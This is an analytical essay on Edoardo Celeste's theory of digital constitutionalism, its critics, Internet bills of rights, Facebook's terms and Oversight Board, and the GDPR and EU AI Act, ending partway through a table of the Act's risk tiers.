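# Edoardo Celeste on digital constitutionalism and EU AI regulation

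## Who Edoardo Celeste is and what Celeste means by digital constitutionalism

Edoardo Celeste is a legal scholar at Dublin City University who works on EU and comparative digital law. Much of Celeste's writing concerns digital constitutionalism, which Celeste defines as the set of values aimed at protecting fundamental rights and balancing powers in the digital environment. Constitutions developed to restrain governments, but technology companies now make decisions about speech and privacy that affect people's rights much as government decisions do. Celeste argues that constitutional values still hold in such a society but need to be translated into rules that apply to companies as well as states.

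According to Celeste's *Curriculum Vitae*, Celeste studied law at Sapienza University in Rome and at Paris II, took a master's in intellectual property and information technology law at King's College London, and completed a doctorate at University College Dublin in 2020. Celeste joined Dublin City University as an assistant professor in September 2019. The university's staff profile, *Dr Edoardo Celeste*, lists Celeste's current title as Associate Professor of Law, Technology and Innovation. Celeste also chairs the Erasmus Mundus master's in law, data and AI and is a founding member of the Digital Constitutionalism Network. Because Celeste studies platform power, it is relevant that Facebook Research funded a project on content governance that Celeste led, according to the ADAPT Centre's profile, *Prof Edoardo Celeste*.

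### Why constitutions fit platforms badly

A constitution sets up the organs of a state, divides power between them and guarantees people certain rights against them. Celeste (2019), in *Digital constitutionalism*, reduces this to two functions, protecting fundamental rights and balancing powers. When modern constitutions took shape, the state was the dominant power, so the duty to respect rights binds the state. It binds companies only indirectly, through laws the state passes. American courts apply this principle as the state action doctrine, which limits constitutional review to the conduct of public bodies.

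A German case from 1999 illustrates the result. A regional court in Bonn ordered the owner of a chat forum to let a banned user back in, because the owner had not laid down rules for the chat beforehand. The judges relied on good faith, a general principle of the civil code, and not on the constitution. They could have reasoned from freedom of expression, since German law has a doctrine, *Drittwirkung*, for applying fundamental rights between private parties.

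Celeste concedes that private violations of rights are nothing new, but argues that interference with rights is now more likely and more intense because a few companies control a large part of daily life for an unprecedented number of people.

### A disturbed balance and the responses to it

The 2019 article starts from an ideal that Celeste calls constitutional equilibrium, in which the constitutional norms of a legal order serve their two functions. Digital technology disturbs this equilibrium in three ways, not all of them bad. It gives people new ways to exercise any right that depends on exchanging information, from free expression and assembly to running a business. It also exposes those rights to new threats, since whoever carries a message can block it, read it or record who is involved. Finally, it shifts power towards the companies that make and run the technology, because they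 decide who may use it and how.

In Celeste's account, each disturbance provokes constitutional counteractions, which are new rules or texts that respond to a problem digital technology has created for existing constitutional norms. France's Constitutional Council in 2009 and Costa Rica's constitutional court in 2010 treated Internet access as a condition for exercising other rights. Data protection law developed from the 1960s, once computers made it possible to build large databases and transfer their contents. As a response to the shift in power, Celeste cites laws that require public bodies to publish information online or give citizens access to documents.

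That last example is odd because freedom-of-information rules restrain the state, while the disturbance was the rise of companies. Celeste later mentions rules that rebalance power between companies and users, but they are Facebook's own principles on transparency and on user participation in changing its terms. The article also mentions the GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, but as a response to threats against rights. The theory most needs evidence of a counteraction to the power of companies, and the 2019 evidence for that consists largely of promises one company chose to make.

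Celeste compares the way a disturbance produces a response to Newton's third law of motion, and finds historical support in the Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio. Bobbio held that human rights arose one after another against existing powers. For example, religious freedom arose out of the wars of religion, and civil liberties arose against absolute monarchs. The comparison with physics claims too much, because Celeste's "law" is an imperative. Anyone who accepts constitutional values ought to try to restore the balance, but people often fail to do what they ought. Celeste also doesn't say how weak or late a response would have to be to count as no response. The article is a literature review with a conceptual proposal, so it can show that scattered rules make sense as answers to a common problem, but not that the problem caused them, let alone that they work.

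The responses come at several levels at once. States amend constitutions, as Greece did in 2001 with a right to participate in the information society, or pass ordinary laws that do constitutional work, such as Brazil's Internet law of 2014, the Marco Civil da Internet. International bodies add treaties, regulations and court rulings. Celeste then goes beyond the state altogether, and this is the contested part. The article counts as constitutional responses:

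- Internet bills of rights, which are non-binding declarations of rights and principles for the digital society, often written by civil society groups;
- the terms of service that platforms set for their users;
- the decisions of arbitrators in disputes over domain names at ICANN, the organisation that coordinates Internet addresses.

Earlier writers had each favoured one or two sources. Brian Fitzgerald relied on private law to limit companies, Paul Berman wanted courts to apply the US constitution to them, and Lex Gill, Dennis Redeker and Urs Gasser used "digital constitutionalism" only for Internet bills of rights. Celeste includes all these sources, and so combines definitions that had seemed to compete.

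### Values and their implementation

Celeste distinguishes between two words that earlier authors often used interchangeably. Digital constitutionalism is the set of values, and constitutionalisation is the process by which those values take effect, through law or other rules. Celeste (2018) explained this most plainly in *What is digital constitutionalism?*, a blog post for general readers, which describes a law that defends Internet users' rights as an output of digital constitutionalism rather than digital constitutionalism itself, and constitutionalisation as "constitutionalism in action". Celeste also explains there that the interest in the term came from needing a shorthand for a doctoral thesis after several failed elevator pitches. Celeste calls the set of values an "ideology" in a neutral sense, not the Marxist sense of beliefs with which people deceive themselves.

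The separation is useful because it lets very different instruments share the same values and lets a critic judge a particular rule against those values. It also allows Celeste to treat constitutionalisation as already under way once people formulate constitutional principles for the Internet, whether or not any legislature has adopted them. Claudia Padovani and Mauro Santaniello, who write on the same subject, instead treat Internet bills of rights as necessary but not sufficient for constitutionalising the Internet.

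Afroditi Marketou, a public lawyer at Université Paris-Est Créteil, questions this distinction in a French round table on Celeste's 2022 book about Internet bills of rights (Marketou, Céleste and Tusseau, 2025, *Autour de l'ouvrage d'Edoardo Celeste, « Digital Constitutionalism »*). Marketou finds it clear in the first part of the book but hard to trace once Celeste turns to the declarations themselves. If any use of constitutional language counts as constitutionalisation, scholars end up repeating the actors' descriptions of themselves, and the theory loses its critical function. This seems right, at least as a warning. Scholars who use the distinction critically must be able to say that a text borrows constitutional language but implements nothing, and that is hard to say if constitutionalisation begins with the first discussion of principles.

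Celeste explains how a value that developed within the state can reach a platform by drawing on the legal theorist Gunther Teubner, who holds that constitutional norms can also arise in parts of society outside the state. In what Teubner calls "generalisation and re-specification", an idea is first separated from its original setting, keeping only its function, and that function is then adapted to a new setting. For example, people first claimed freedom of expression against governments. Arbitrators in some domain-name disputes took the general principle and developed their own version for the registration of Internet names, without directly citing any state's constitution.

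Celeste does the same with constitutionalism as a whole, removing the state and keeping two functions, the protection of rights and the balancing of powers. Where companies can infringe rights too, these functions require limits on companies as well as governments.

Celeste's 2019 article adopts the translation procedure without the test of effectiveness in Teubner's own theory. Angelo Jr Golia, a legal scholar at the University of Trento, explains this test in Golia (2023), *Critique of digital constitutionalism*. Effective constitutionalisation requires norms that both enable and limit the medium a social system runs on, such as power in politics or money in the economy, and enough pressure from outside the system.

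### Four approaches

Other scholars took up the term in the following years, and Celeste returned to the literature in a 2025 book chapter, *Conceptual Approaches to Digital Constitutionalism*. The chapter sorts authors by where they look for constitutional answers to digital problems. "Functional" here means judging whether a rule is constitutional by what it does, whatever its formal legal rank.

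| Approach | Rules its authors examine | Examples Celeste gives |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Constitutions, acts of constitutional rank, rulings of courts with constitutional review | Pollicino, De Gregorio |
| Functional and legal | Ordinary law that does a constitutional job, such as contract law | Fitzgerald, Suzor |
| Functional and socio-legal | Platform rules, domain-name decisions, Internet bills of rights | Padovani, Redeker, Golia, Celeste |
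| Holistic | All of these, as complements to one another | Celeste |

Nicolas Suzor was the first to use "digital constitutionalism" consistently to mean limiting the power of private companies. Suzor accepts that a platform may make its own rules, since users consent to them, but wants contract law to hold those rules to the standards of the rule of law. Oreste Pollicino and Giovanni De Gregorio work much closer to the classical sources. Pollicino studies how the Court of Justice of the European Union has protected digital rights. De Gregorio describes Europe's shift from "digital liberalism", in which economic interests dominated, to a digital constitutionalism in which courts led the defence of rights against platforms.

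The Bonn chat-forum case illustrates the difference. Someone who follows Suzor can count the judgment as a success, because private law served a constitutional function by stopping an owner from punishing a user without prior rules. A strict traditionalist would look for a constitutional source, find only the civil code, and stop there. A socio-legal scholar would ask what rules the forum had after the judgment. Celeste's holistic scholar would ask about all of this, and also why the judges did not rely on the constitution.

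That last question matters to Celeste because it may reveal what Celeste calls constitutional anaemia, the failure of existing constitutional norms to address digital problems. In *Digital constitutionalism*, a short socio-legal article, Celeste (2024) recommends looking at informal texts partly because they help to diagnose such failures. The article leaves open which mix of instruments would remedy them.

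Celeste notes that the groups in two earlier typologies overlap, but the groups in Celeste's own map do too. The holistic approach contains the other three by definition, and Celeste appears under two headings. The map also counts De Gregorio as traditional, whereas Jane Reis Gonçalves Pereira and Clara Iglesias Keller had put De Gregorio with the authors who study state and non-state limits on companies. These problems don't matter much if the map is only meant to help authors say what they count as constitutional, which is roughly how Celeste presents it.

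### Is the concept too vague, or too neutral?

Critics of the theory's breadth include two of Celeste's close colleagues, Iglesias Keller and Róisín Á Costello, who have both co-edited books with Celeste. According to Celeste, Pereira and Iglesias Keller argue that the term covers too many actors, sources and mechanisms, and that the resulting conceptual disarray weakens its value for knowledge. Celeste answers that the variety reflects a complicated reality, and that "constitution" has never had a single agreed definition either. But Celeste concedes that supporters of the concept should explain better how it relates to older constitutional theories.

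The answer is only partly convincing, because lawyers who disagree about the meaning of "constitution" can still point to documents that everyone accepts as examples. There is no such agreement on examples of the constitutionalisation of the digital environment. Celeste counts terms of service among the constitutional responses, but critics such as Costello deny that they belong there.

A related complaint is that Celeste has taken the politics out of the concept. Rachel Griffin proposes an openly left-wing version that aims to limit the power of technology corporations. Golia thinks Celeste's idea of counteractions captures the task well but calls the neutral notion of ideology "sanitized". Golia would rather study how digital technologies shape people as social subjects, for instance through work, gender or citizenship. Golia thinks this would make it harder for companies to use constitutional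 language as cover. Golia also objects to the idea that an equilibrium has been lost, because in Golia's view constitutional law before the Internet had none and merely hid its absence.

Celeste replies that the values have a clear ideological position, that of contemporary constitutionalism, and that "equilibrium" meant that constitutional norms offered an answer to the problems of the analogue society, even if practice fell short, not that there were no problems. This clears up a misunderstanding but doesn't resolve the main disagreement, because Golia's complaint concerns the norms as well as the practice. Golia argues that state-centred constitutions left questions about power in society unaddressed long before platforms existed. If that is correct, restoring the old normative balance would also restore that gap. The appeal to contemporary constitutionalism also doesn't settle what should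 happen when its values conflict, for example when a platform sets its freedom to conduct a business against a user's freedom of expression, whereas Griffin's version does take a side.

### Can a contract do a constitution's work?

In *Faux ami?*, Costello (2023), then also at Dublin City University, criticises the stretching of constitutionalism beyond its proper range. Under Costello's test, any system of rule, public or private, can be constitutional if it meets a "normative core". The system must place structural restraints on the central authority and bind that authority to them. Its rules must be clear, accessible, prospective and free of arbitrary enforcement. The people subject to the rules must be able to rely on them as of right and challenge breaches. The authority must also respect certain basic rights, such as privacy and free expression.

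Costello argues that platforms fail this test because their relationship with users is contractual. The company sets the limits of its own power and can change them without users' approval. Users may sue for breach of contract or invoke consumer law, but consumer law mostly requires companies to tell people about their powers, which does not restrain those powers. Costello would drop the constitutional label and speak of "private policy". Suzor's account fares best because it spells out legal certainty, due process and equal application of the rules, though Costello doubts that even this account secures real structural restraint.

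Costello's assessment of Celeste is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Costello calls Celeste's definition "broadly correct" as a summary of what the various authors have in common, and thinks it works where states extend constitutional values to private actors, but not as a description of the relationship between a platform and its users. Costello also reads Celeste as announcing a new era of constitutionalism, which is probably a misunderstanding. The accepted manuscript of Celeste's 2019 article contains a sentence to that effect, but the next sentence contradicts it, so the word "not" is most likely missing. In 2024 Celeste wrote of making constitutionalism evolve without revolutionising it.

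Celeste's main defence in the 2025 chapter is that constitutionalism serves as a lens. Scholars use standards developed for states to assess how far a platform has progressed towards them, without calling its rules a constitution or flattering the company. Constitutional norms inside and beyond the state can then make up for each other's shortcomings. Celeste adds that every theory of constitutionalism beyond the state has long faced the same objections, which is true but does not answer them.

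The lens argument is good, and Costello could accept most of it. But Celeste's theory also includes a stronger claim. In 2019 he treated companies' internal rules as constitutional responses themselves, not just as objects to measure. A rule can be both, but then Celeste needs a threshold that separates rules that protect users from rules that only sound as if they do. Costello's list provides one. In his reply, Celeste warns against expecting private governance to copy the state in full, but he doesn't offer an alternative threshold.

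### Rights without a separation of powers

Guillaume Tusseau, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris, raises a different problem in the round table with Marketou and colleagues. Under Article 16 of the French Declaration of 1789, a society has no constitution unless it guarantees rights and separates powers. Tusseau finds that work on digital constitutionalism rarely treats the two together, and that Celeste's book deals mainly with rights.

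The omission matters because platforms write their own terms of use, which most users accept unread, then apply them and settle the resulting disputes, often by algorithm. Tusseau sees this as a complete fusion of legislative, executive and judicial power, which eighteenth-century constitutions were meant to prevent. Adding rights may not help much. If the body that decides complaints belongs to the company, as Tusseau says of Meta's Oversight Board, a stronger right to a remedy gives the company a larger role in judging its own conduct.

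Tusseau then asks whether constitutionalism helped to create the problem. American free-speech law kept the state from regulating online communication, which left companies free to regulate it. In 2020 France's Constitutional Council faced a similar choice over a law against online hate, where protecting speakers from the state could mean letting platforms control their speech. Anyone who proposes to translate constitutional values for the digital world has to consider that a faithful translation of some of those values could protect the companies.

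The published round table contains Celeste's summary of the book but no reply to Tusseau or Marketou. Celeste's definition includes the balancing of powers, which arguably covers Tusseau's subject. But Celeste uses the phrase mainly for relations between states, companies and individuals, while Tusseau asks how functions are divided inside one of them. Even if parliament and the courts kept a platform firmly in check from outside, the platform could still write, enforce and judge its own rules.

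## What Celeste found in Internet bills of rights and platform rules

Celeste's main evidence for the theory comes from two kinds of informal text, Internet bills of rights and platforms' terms of service. The longest study is the 2022 open-access book *Digital Constitutionalism: The Role of Internet Bills of Rights*, which grew out of Celeste's doctoral thesis. In the book, Celeste asks why people with no power to amend a constitution write texts that look like one, and what lawyers can learn from them.

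### How Celeste chose the declarations

Celeste compiled a list of 199 texts, starting from documents that earlier scholars had discussed as Internet bills of rights and finding more by searching the web for phrases such as "digital magna carta". A text only had to set out rights or principles for the digital society to be included, so the list contains manifestos, codes of conduct, European Commission discussion papers and national laws.

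Celeste narrowed the list to 26 texts, dating from 1997 to 2016, for close reading. Celeste looked for texts that resembled the Italian Declaration of Internet Rights, meaning comprehensive charters in the style of the old declarations of rights, ideally produced through discussion among many groups. A parliamentary committee drafted the Italian declaration, and the lower house endorsed it in 2015 without making it law. The jurist Stefano Rodotà, who had long campaigned for such a charter, helped write it.

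By a rough count, 15 of the 26 documents came from individuals or civil society. They include Robert Gelman's 1997 Declaration of Human Rights in Cyberspace and texts by the writers' association PEN International and users of the discussion site Reddit. Nine came from public bodies or legislators, including the Council of Europe, UNESCO and a Philippine senator. The other two came from bodies that mix officials with companies and civil society. Only Brazil's Marco Civil is binding law.

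This selection limits what the book can prove. Celeste emphasizes the constitutional language in these texts and the inclusive discussions behind them, but he chose the texts partly for those features. The list of 199 would better show how common the features are, but Celeste uses it mainly for comparison. The contents of the 26 texts are more informative, though a sample built around the Italian declaration will tend to cover the same topics.

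### What the authors want

Celeste sorts the contents of these documents by how far they depart from older rights. Some rights, such as human dignity, appear unchanged. The drafters mostly insist that freedom of expression applies online as it does offline. Other rights change more. The drafters derive net neutrality, the rule that network operators treat all traffic alike, from the right to equal treatment. From privacy they derive rights to anonymity and encryption and a ban on mass surveillance. They also extend due process, which traditionally protects people against courts and officials, to platforms that judge what users post.

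Celeste then identifies several rights that have become independent of their origins, including data protection. Some authors still treat it as part of privacy, but many protect any information about a person, private or not. The Italian declaration bases the right on dignity and identity as well as privacy. A Nigerian bill would let heirs inherit a person's passwords and data. A European charter sponsored by the German foundation Zeit-Stiftung reserves decisions about life, death and loss of liberty for human beings.

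It's hard to see data protection as something constitutions lacked, at least in Europe. The EU Charter gave it its own article in 2000, when only two of the 26 texts existed, and Celeste notes that their authors took many provisions from existing data protection laws.

Electronic democracy covers demands that governments answer requests for information online, publish reusable data without waiting for a request, and let people take part in decisions and use public services over the Internet. The Just Net Coalition, which published the Delhi Declaration in 2014, also wanted every public service to be available to people without Internet access.

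The last of these rights Celeste describes is the right to a digital public forum, an Internet with an open and decentralised architecture that serves the public interest and that no single group governs alone. The Delhi authors go furthest and would make email, search and social networking available to everyone as public goods. Celeste takes the phrase "digital public forum" from an Italian-language charter of 2014 and assembles the rest from provisions scattered across many texts. The right is therefore partly Celeste's own construction, and it would be an overstatement to say that all these authors asked for it.

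The 26 texts differ in what they set out to regulate. In 23 of them the stated subject includes the Internet, but others refer only to "cyberspace", "digital media" or the "information society". Celeste takes this as a sign that lawyers need to define the field before they can write lasting constitutional rules.

### From a demand to a gap in the constitution

Celeste calls the declarations a litmus test of the health of constitutional systems. He reasons that people write a new right, or rewrite an old one, because existing law no longer expresses something their society needs. A lawyer can then compare the declarations with constitutions to find where the law has fallen behind. From that comparison, Celeste diagnoses constitutional anaemia.

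The right to Internet access is one example. Celeste asks why people argue about a right to the Internet but not about a right to a toothbrush, since both are useful. His answer is that the Internet supports every right that depends on exchanging information, from looking for a job to organising a protest. Many of the 26 texts list access first. They call for affordable connections, public access points and lessons in using the technology, and they would allow disconnection only as a last resort and after a fair procedure.

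Some binding laws also protect internet access. Greece has required the state to facilitate access to electronic information since 2001, and Ecuador's 2008 constitution contains a right of universal access to information and communication technologies. In 2009, the French parliament passed a law that let an administrative authority cut off people whose connections were used to infringe copyright. The Constitutional Council held that the freedom of communication in the Declaration of 1789 now included access to online services, and that only a court could restrict it in this way. Brazil's Marco Civil, from 2014, treats internet access as essential to citizenship.

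The French ruling counts against the diagnosis of anaemia, because the judges relied on a text more than two centuries old. The dates also count against it, since 21 of the 26 declarations appeared in 2010 or later, after Greece, Ecuador and France had acted. But the French ruling only protects an existing connection. It doesn't oblige the state to build a network or keep prices down, and the declarations call for both. French constitutional law may well have a gap, then, but it is narrower than "Internet access" as a whole.

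Some critics reject a right to Internet access altogether. Vint Cerf, one of the engineers who designed the Internet, argues that access is a means to other rights and not a right in itself. On that view, the many declarations demanding access show only how useful the Internet has become. Celeste replies that by making so many rights easier to exercise, the Internet also raises the standard at which people expect to exercise them, so people without access fall behind. This is a good argument for a policy of wide access, but the number of declarations can't settle whether that policy belongs in a constitution.

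### Do the declarations have any influence?

The legal scholar Kinfe Yilma argued in 2017 that Internet bills of rights risk "rights inflation", in which a growing number of declared rights makes each count for less. Yilma saw little evidence that existing human rights law fails to cover digital life, and thought the real problem was enforcement. Yilma also objected that the drafting efforts were scattered and came mostly from Western countries.

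Celeste answers that the declarations compensate for the slowness of formal lawmaking and stimulate it with new ideas. They are not meant to replace other constitutional instruments or to have equal standing with them. Although the efforts are scattered, Celeste prefers many drafts over a long period to a single founding act, and cites Cicero's praise of the Roman constitution as the work of many men over several centuries.

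The reply to the inflation charge has a weakness. A declaration without legal force can't itself add to the stock of legal rights, but if the declarations stimulate lawmakers as Celeste hopes, the new rights will enter binding law and Yilma's worry will apply again. The reply also doesn't address enforcement. A person may demand a right because the constitution lacks it, or because the constitution contains it but nobody applies it, and the two declarations could look identical.

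In the round table on the book, Afroditi Marketou doubts that the declarations have much influence, because the people who exercise power over the Internet don't take them into account. Celeste presents their lack of legal force as an advantage, since it leaves authors free to experiment and lets more people take part. Marketou wonders whether the ideal constitution for the Internet would then have no binding force at all. In Marketou's view, a constitution is primarily meant to found a legitimate public power and bind those who govern.

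Celeste concedes in the book that these texts have hardly any legal influence, and leaves it to future research to find out how far their message has reached constitutions and companies' own rules. The claim about stimulation therefore remains a hypothesis. Reading declarations can show what their writers wanted and how they phrased it, but not whether a legislator or a platform read them, or whether anyone's rights improved as a result. Even close similarity between a declaration and a later law is weak evidence of influence, because both may have copied an older law, as happened with data protection.

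Brazil would be a good place to test the hypothesis. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee published ten principles for Internet governance in 2009, and the Marco Civil followed five years later. Both are in Celeste's sample of 26. Testing whether the principles shaped the law would require the successive drafts, the consultation records and interviews with participants.

### Facebook's constitutional language

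Platforms can enforce the rules they write, unlike most groups that write declarations. In *Terms of service and bills of rights*, Celeste (2018) reviewed the terms of the main social networks and found that Facebook's stood out for their constitutional language, so the article is more a study of one unusual company than a comparison of platforms. Celeste compared Facebook's terms with several bills of rights for social media users, including one that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, published in 2010. Celeste examined whether these texts performed a constitutional function, aspired to one, or only sounded as if they did.

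In February 2009, after users protested against a change to its terms, Facebook proposed ten Principles, including a "Freedom to Share and Connect", and a new contract called the Statement of Rights and Responsibilities (Facebook, 2009). The principle of "Fundamental Equality" covers every "Person", which Facebook defined to include advertisers and developers. Equality in a constitution usually protects people against those with more power, but Facebook's version also guaranteed advertisers access to the service.

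Another principle was closer to a real constitutional safeguard. Facebook promised not to remove people for reasons other than those in the Statement. The Bonn chat-forum owner broke this rule by banning a user without having set any rules. The rule's value depends on who can change the Statement, however, and Facebook offered users a say in changes while keeping control of the drafting. According to FindLaw's *Is Facebook's New Bill of Rights a Lasting Policy Change?*, a commentary from the time, users could comment for 30 days, after which Facebook would revise the documents and put them to a vote.

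Facebook treated the result of a user vote as binding only if 30 per cent of active users took part. In November 2012 it proposed to abolish the voting system, and most of the roughly 670,000 people who voted on the proposal in December opposed it. Facebook had about a billion users, so the vote fell far short of the some 300 million needed, and the company abolished the system. In 2018 it dropped the title "Statement of Rights and Responsibilities" and went back to "Terms of Service".

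Celeste concluded that neither Facebook's terms nor the users' bills of rights currently played a constitutionalising role. Celeste explained why most clearly in *A constitution for social media?*, a summary for the Berlin research institute HIIG. Nobody can enforce the users' bills, and Facebook's terms are "intrinsically biased and undemocratic". Celeste still saw constitutional aspirations in both. A cynic could dismiss Facebook's language as marketing, Celeste wrote, but marketing couldn't explain why individuals and non-governmental organisations wrote similar texts. This argument is mostly fair, but one of the bills the article cites came from Ello, a social network that competed with Facebook and so had reason to advertise respect for users.

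### The Oversight Board and the problem of legitimacy

Facebook, now Meta, later created the Oversight Board, which looks more like a constitutional safeguard than the votes did. The Board began work in 2020 and reviews decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy advice does not. In one of its first cases, an automated system had removed a Brazilian user's Instagram post about breast cancer because it showed nipples. The Board ruled against the removal and recommended that the company improve its automated detection and tell users when automation had been used against them.

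Celeste's book discusses a 2018 report by David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression. Kaye wanted platforms to define their rules in advance and allow appeals, and proposed an independent "social media council". Celeste reads this as a translation of due process. He adds that such rules develop slowly because constitutional law did not already place comparable duties on companies. A right to get government documents online, by contrast, extends existing duties of the state.

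The Oversight Board meets some of Kaye's demands, but Meta created it and funds it through a trust. Marketou warns against calling it a court when it depends on the company whose power it is supposed to limit. Calling it a court could also encourage a drift towards rule by judges.

Guillaume Tusseau objects more broadly that constitutional language lends companies legitimacy. A constitution limits power, but it also organises and strengthens it. Because people associate the vocabulary with the struggle against oppression, anyone who uses it becomes difficult to argue against. Tusseau cites Luz Helena Orozco, who sees a risk that digital constitutionalism will become a marketing strategy for private powers.

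Celeste had raised this suspicion in 2018, in the remark about marketing. The later reply, the lens argument of the 2025 chapter, is that testing a platform doesn't mean endorsing it. Two unflattering results support this reply. Facebook failed Celeste's own test, and Suzor found that the terms of 15 major platforms did poorly when measured against rule-of-law values such as transparency and fair enforcement.

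The reply works for scholars who apply the test and publish the result. But a company can still use the constitutional language and omit the result, which is Tusseau and Orozco's main worry. Celeste's broader theory makes this easier because it counts platforms' terms among the constitutional responses to digital technology, even though this study found that they don't yet serve that function.

### Which standard should platforms follow?

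In the 2022 collection *Constitutionalising Social Media*, Celeste, Heldt and Iglesias Keller ask how far social media strains constitutional principles and how to build safeguards into the way it is run. One answer is to write out platforms' rules in full and add fair procedures. Celeste argues that neither step is enough until people have decided which values the rules should serve. He expects national courts to help identify those values as they hear disputes between users and platforms.

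*The Content Governance Dilemma* (2023), which Celeste wrote with Nicola Palladino, Dennis Redeker and Yilma, is about which values platforms should follow when they govern content. It came from the content governance project that Facebook Research funded. The four authors examine international human rights law, civil society declarations and the platforms' own policies. The dilemma is that a platform that follows its own values imposes a private company's preferences on people around the world. Human rights law is the alternative, but its standards were written for states and are too general to decide what happens to a particular post.

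Celeste and his co-authors propose to resolve this by keeping human rights law as the common basis and using civil society's declarations to work out what it means for platforms. This role for the declarations is more modest than diagnosing anaemia, and more convincing, because a proposal can help someone draft a moderation policy even if it isn't reliable evidence about the state of constitutional law. But the method has the same limit as the 2022 book, because comparing policies with standards shows what platforms have promised, not how their moderators and algorithms treat users. Facebook's funding doesn't invalidate the comparison, but the company had an interest in the question.

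Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries to explain in clear language what they restrict and how they moderate, including their use of algorithms. They must enforce those restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights under the EU Charter. These rules have applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to other intermediaries since February 2024. The European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Act.

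If Meta removed an EU user's breast cancer post today, the user could therefore do more than appeal to a body that Meta set up. The user could argue that the removal was disproportionate, complain to the platform, take the dispute to a certified outside body whose decision would not be binding, and go to court. Celeste can fairly count this as legislation bringing constitutional values into a private contract. But it also supports Marketou's argument that concrete legal tools do more than constitutional language. Marketou gives the Act's duty of diligence as an example of such a tool, and names it among the most effective legal defences against platforms at present.

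Article 14 requires companies to respect fundamental rights when they apply and enforce their restrictions, but the text doesn't clearly extend this duty to their choice of restrictions. If a platform banned all images of nipples, with no exception for medical subjects, a user could certainly challenge a careless removal, but might not be able to use Article 14 to challenge the ban itself.

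## How Celeste reads the GDPR and the AI Act

The GDPR has the same legal rank as any other EU regulation, and the EU can amend it in the same way. Celeste and De Gregorio (2022), in *Digital Humanism*, nevertheless argue that it plays a "para-constitutional role", because it turns constitutional principles into working rules for a society in which algorithms make decisions about people. Their argument applies the functional approach to binding law. The GDPR is also a response to the power of companies that the companies did not write themselves, which Celeste's 2019 article had few examples of.

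### A human judge for important decisions

The argument relies mostly on Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Lawyers generally read this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

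The rule came from France, where the government proposed in 1976 that no court or public authority should assess human behaviour by automated processing alone. The 1978 law was stricter for judges, who could not base such an assessment even partly on an automated personality profile. No other European country had a comparable rule when the EU adopted one in its 1995 Data Protection Directive. The OECD's 1980 guidelines and the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention did not include one either.

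Celeste and De Gregorio think the EU could adopt a French rule because it expressed values that European constitutions share. That may justify the choice but doesn't explain it well, since for 17 years only French legislators drew this conclusion from those values. The European Commission's reason in 1990 was that people have an interest in taking part in important decisions about themselves, and lose the chance to do so when institutions decide based only on their "data shadow". That sounds more like the right to a hearing than human dignity, the value Celeste and De Gregorio emphasize most.

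Celeste and De Gregorio give two reasons why a machine should not decide alone. The first is that machines make mistakes, may discriminate, and can repeat an error for longer than a person would. The second applies even to a very good machine. They imagine one that understands human nature at 99.9 per cent, and say that Article 22 exists to protect the remaining 0.1. In their view, reducing a life to data treats the person as an object, which post-war constitutions set out to prevent after the Nazi camps had turned people into serial numbers. They cite the constitution of Bremen, which explicitly ranks human beings above technology and machines. They call this outlook "digital humanism", and it also places human dignity above economic efficiency.

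Concern about error and concern for dignity would produce different laws. A legislator worried about error should demand testing, good data and a working appeal, and could dispense with the human once the machine proved more reliable. Only the dignity argument requires a person whatever the error rate. But it does not easily explain why Article 22 is limited to fully automated decisions, since an official who adds up points from a fixed table also reduces an applicant to digits.

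The exceptions are another difficulty, as Celeste and De Gregorio recognize. The EU Charter calls dignity inviolable, so it's strange that a contract could set it aside. Their answer is that a person facing an automated decision can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. This helps, but it means that protection of a supposedly inviolable value depends on people knowing about these rights and using them. Celeste and De Gregorio also concede that human review costs money and does not in itself remove bias.

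They read these procedural rights as extending due process from courts and officials to companies, with the added requirement that the judge be human, which once went without saying. They link the rule of law to Articles 13 and 15, which require a company to disclose that it uses automated decisions and to explain their logic. They compare this to requiring a ruler to follow laws laid down in advance. The comparison is only partly apt, because a company that explains its criteria may still have bad ones and may change them soon afterwards.

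### What this adds to the Charter

Article 8 of the Charter already protects personal data. It requires fair processing for specified purposes, gives people access to data about them, and puts an independent authority in charge of compliance. It does not mention automated decisions. Celeste and De Gregorio read Article 22 of the GDPR as mainly protecting dignity, a separate Charter right, and as directly requiring private companies to protect it. In doubtful cases, a judge who follows this reading would prefer the interpretation that keeps a human responsible.

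Such a case reached the Court of Justice in 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued in effect that it only calculated scores and that the banks took the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Celeste and De Gregorio could welcome the result, but the Court didn't need a theory of dignity to reach it, since it relied mainly on the point that splitting the work between the agency and the bank would otherwise leave people unprotected.

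The article is an interpretation, and its authors admit that the principles they find are often implied or even unconscious. It can show that the provisions fit together as an expression of constitutional values, but not that legislators had those values in mind or that people get better decisions as a result, which would take historical and empirical evidence.

### What Celeste says about the AI Act

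Celeste's work on AI regulation is mostly about trade, autonomy and compliance, and it should not be read as a constitutional doctrine of the AI Act. In *EU AI Policies and the Price of Digital Sovereignty*, Henriquez Diaz and Celeste (2025) credit the EU with the first coherent set of rules to guide and limit AI. They argue that strict requirements help the EU influence standards abroad, but that foreign companies can see the cost of compliance as a trade barrier. They also argue that the EU cannot defend fundamental values effectively without some independence from foreign technology. This gives the EU a reason to want the power to make its own rules, but it doesn't establish that its AI rules do what a constitution does.

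In February 2025, Celeste gave a talk on whether pursuing digital independence in AI leads to protectionism. The abstract, in Maynooth University's *Edoardo Celeste presented on Artificial Intelligence and EU Digital Sovereignty Strategies* (2025), doesn't mention the AI Act. In June 2026, the Digital Constitutionalism Network (2026) announced an article that Celeste wrote with Tytti Rintamäki, Delaram Golpayegani, Dave Lewis and Harshvardhan Pandit. The article compares the impact assessments that the GDPR and the AI Act require, and is probably the closest Celeste comes to discussing how the Act protects rights.

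### How the Act works

The AI Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for, and the duties increase with the risk.

| Risk | Examples | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; predicting crime from a personality profile alone; scraping the web to build face databases | A ban |
| High | Recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, policing, migration; safety parts of regulated products | Duties on data quality, records, accuracy and human oversight |
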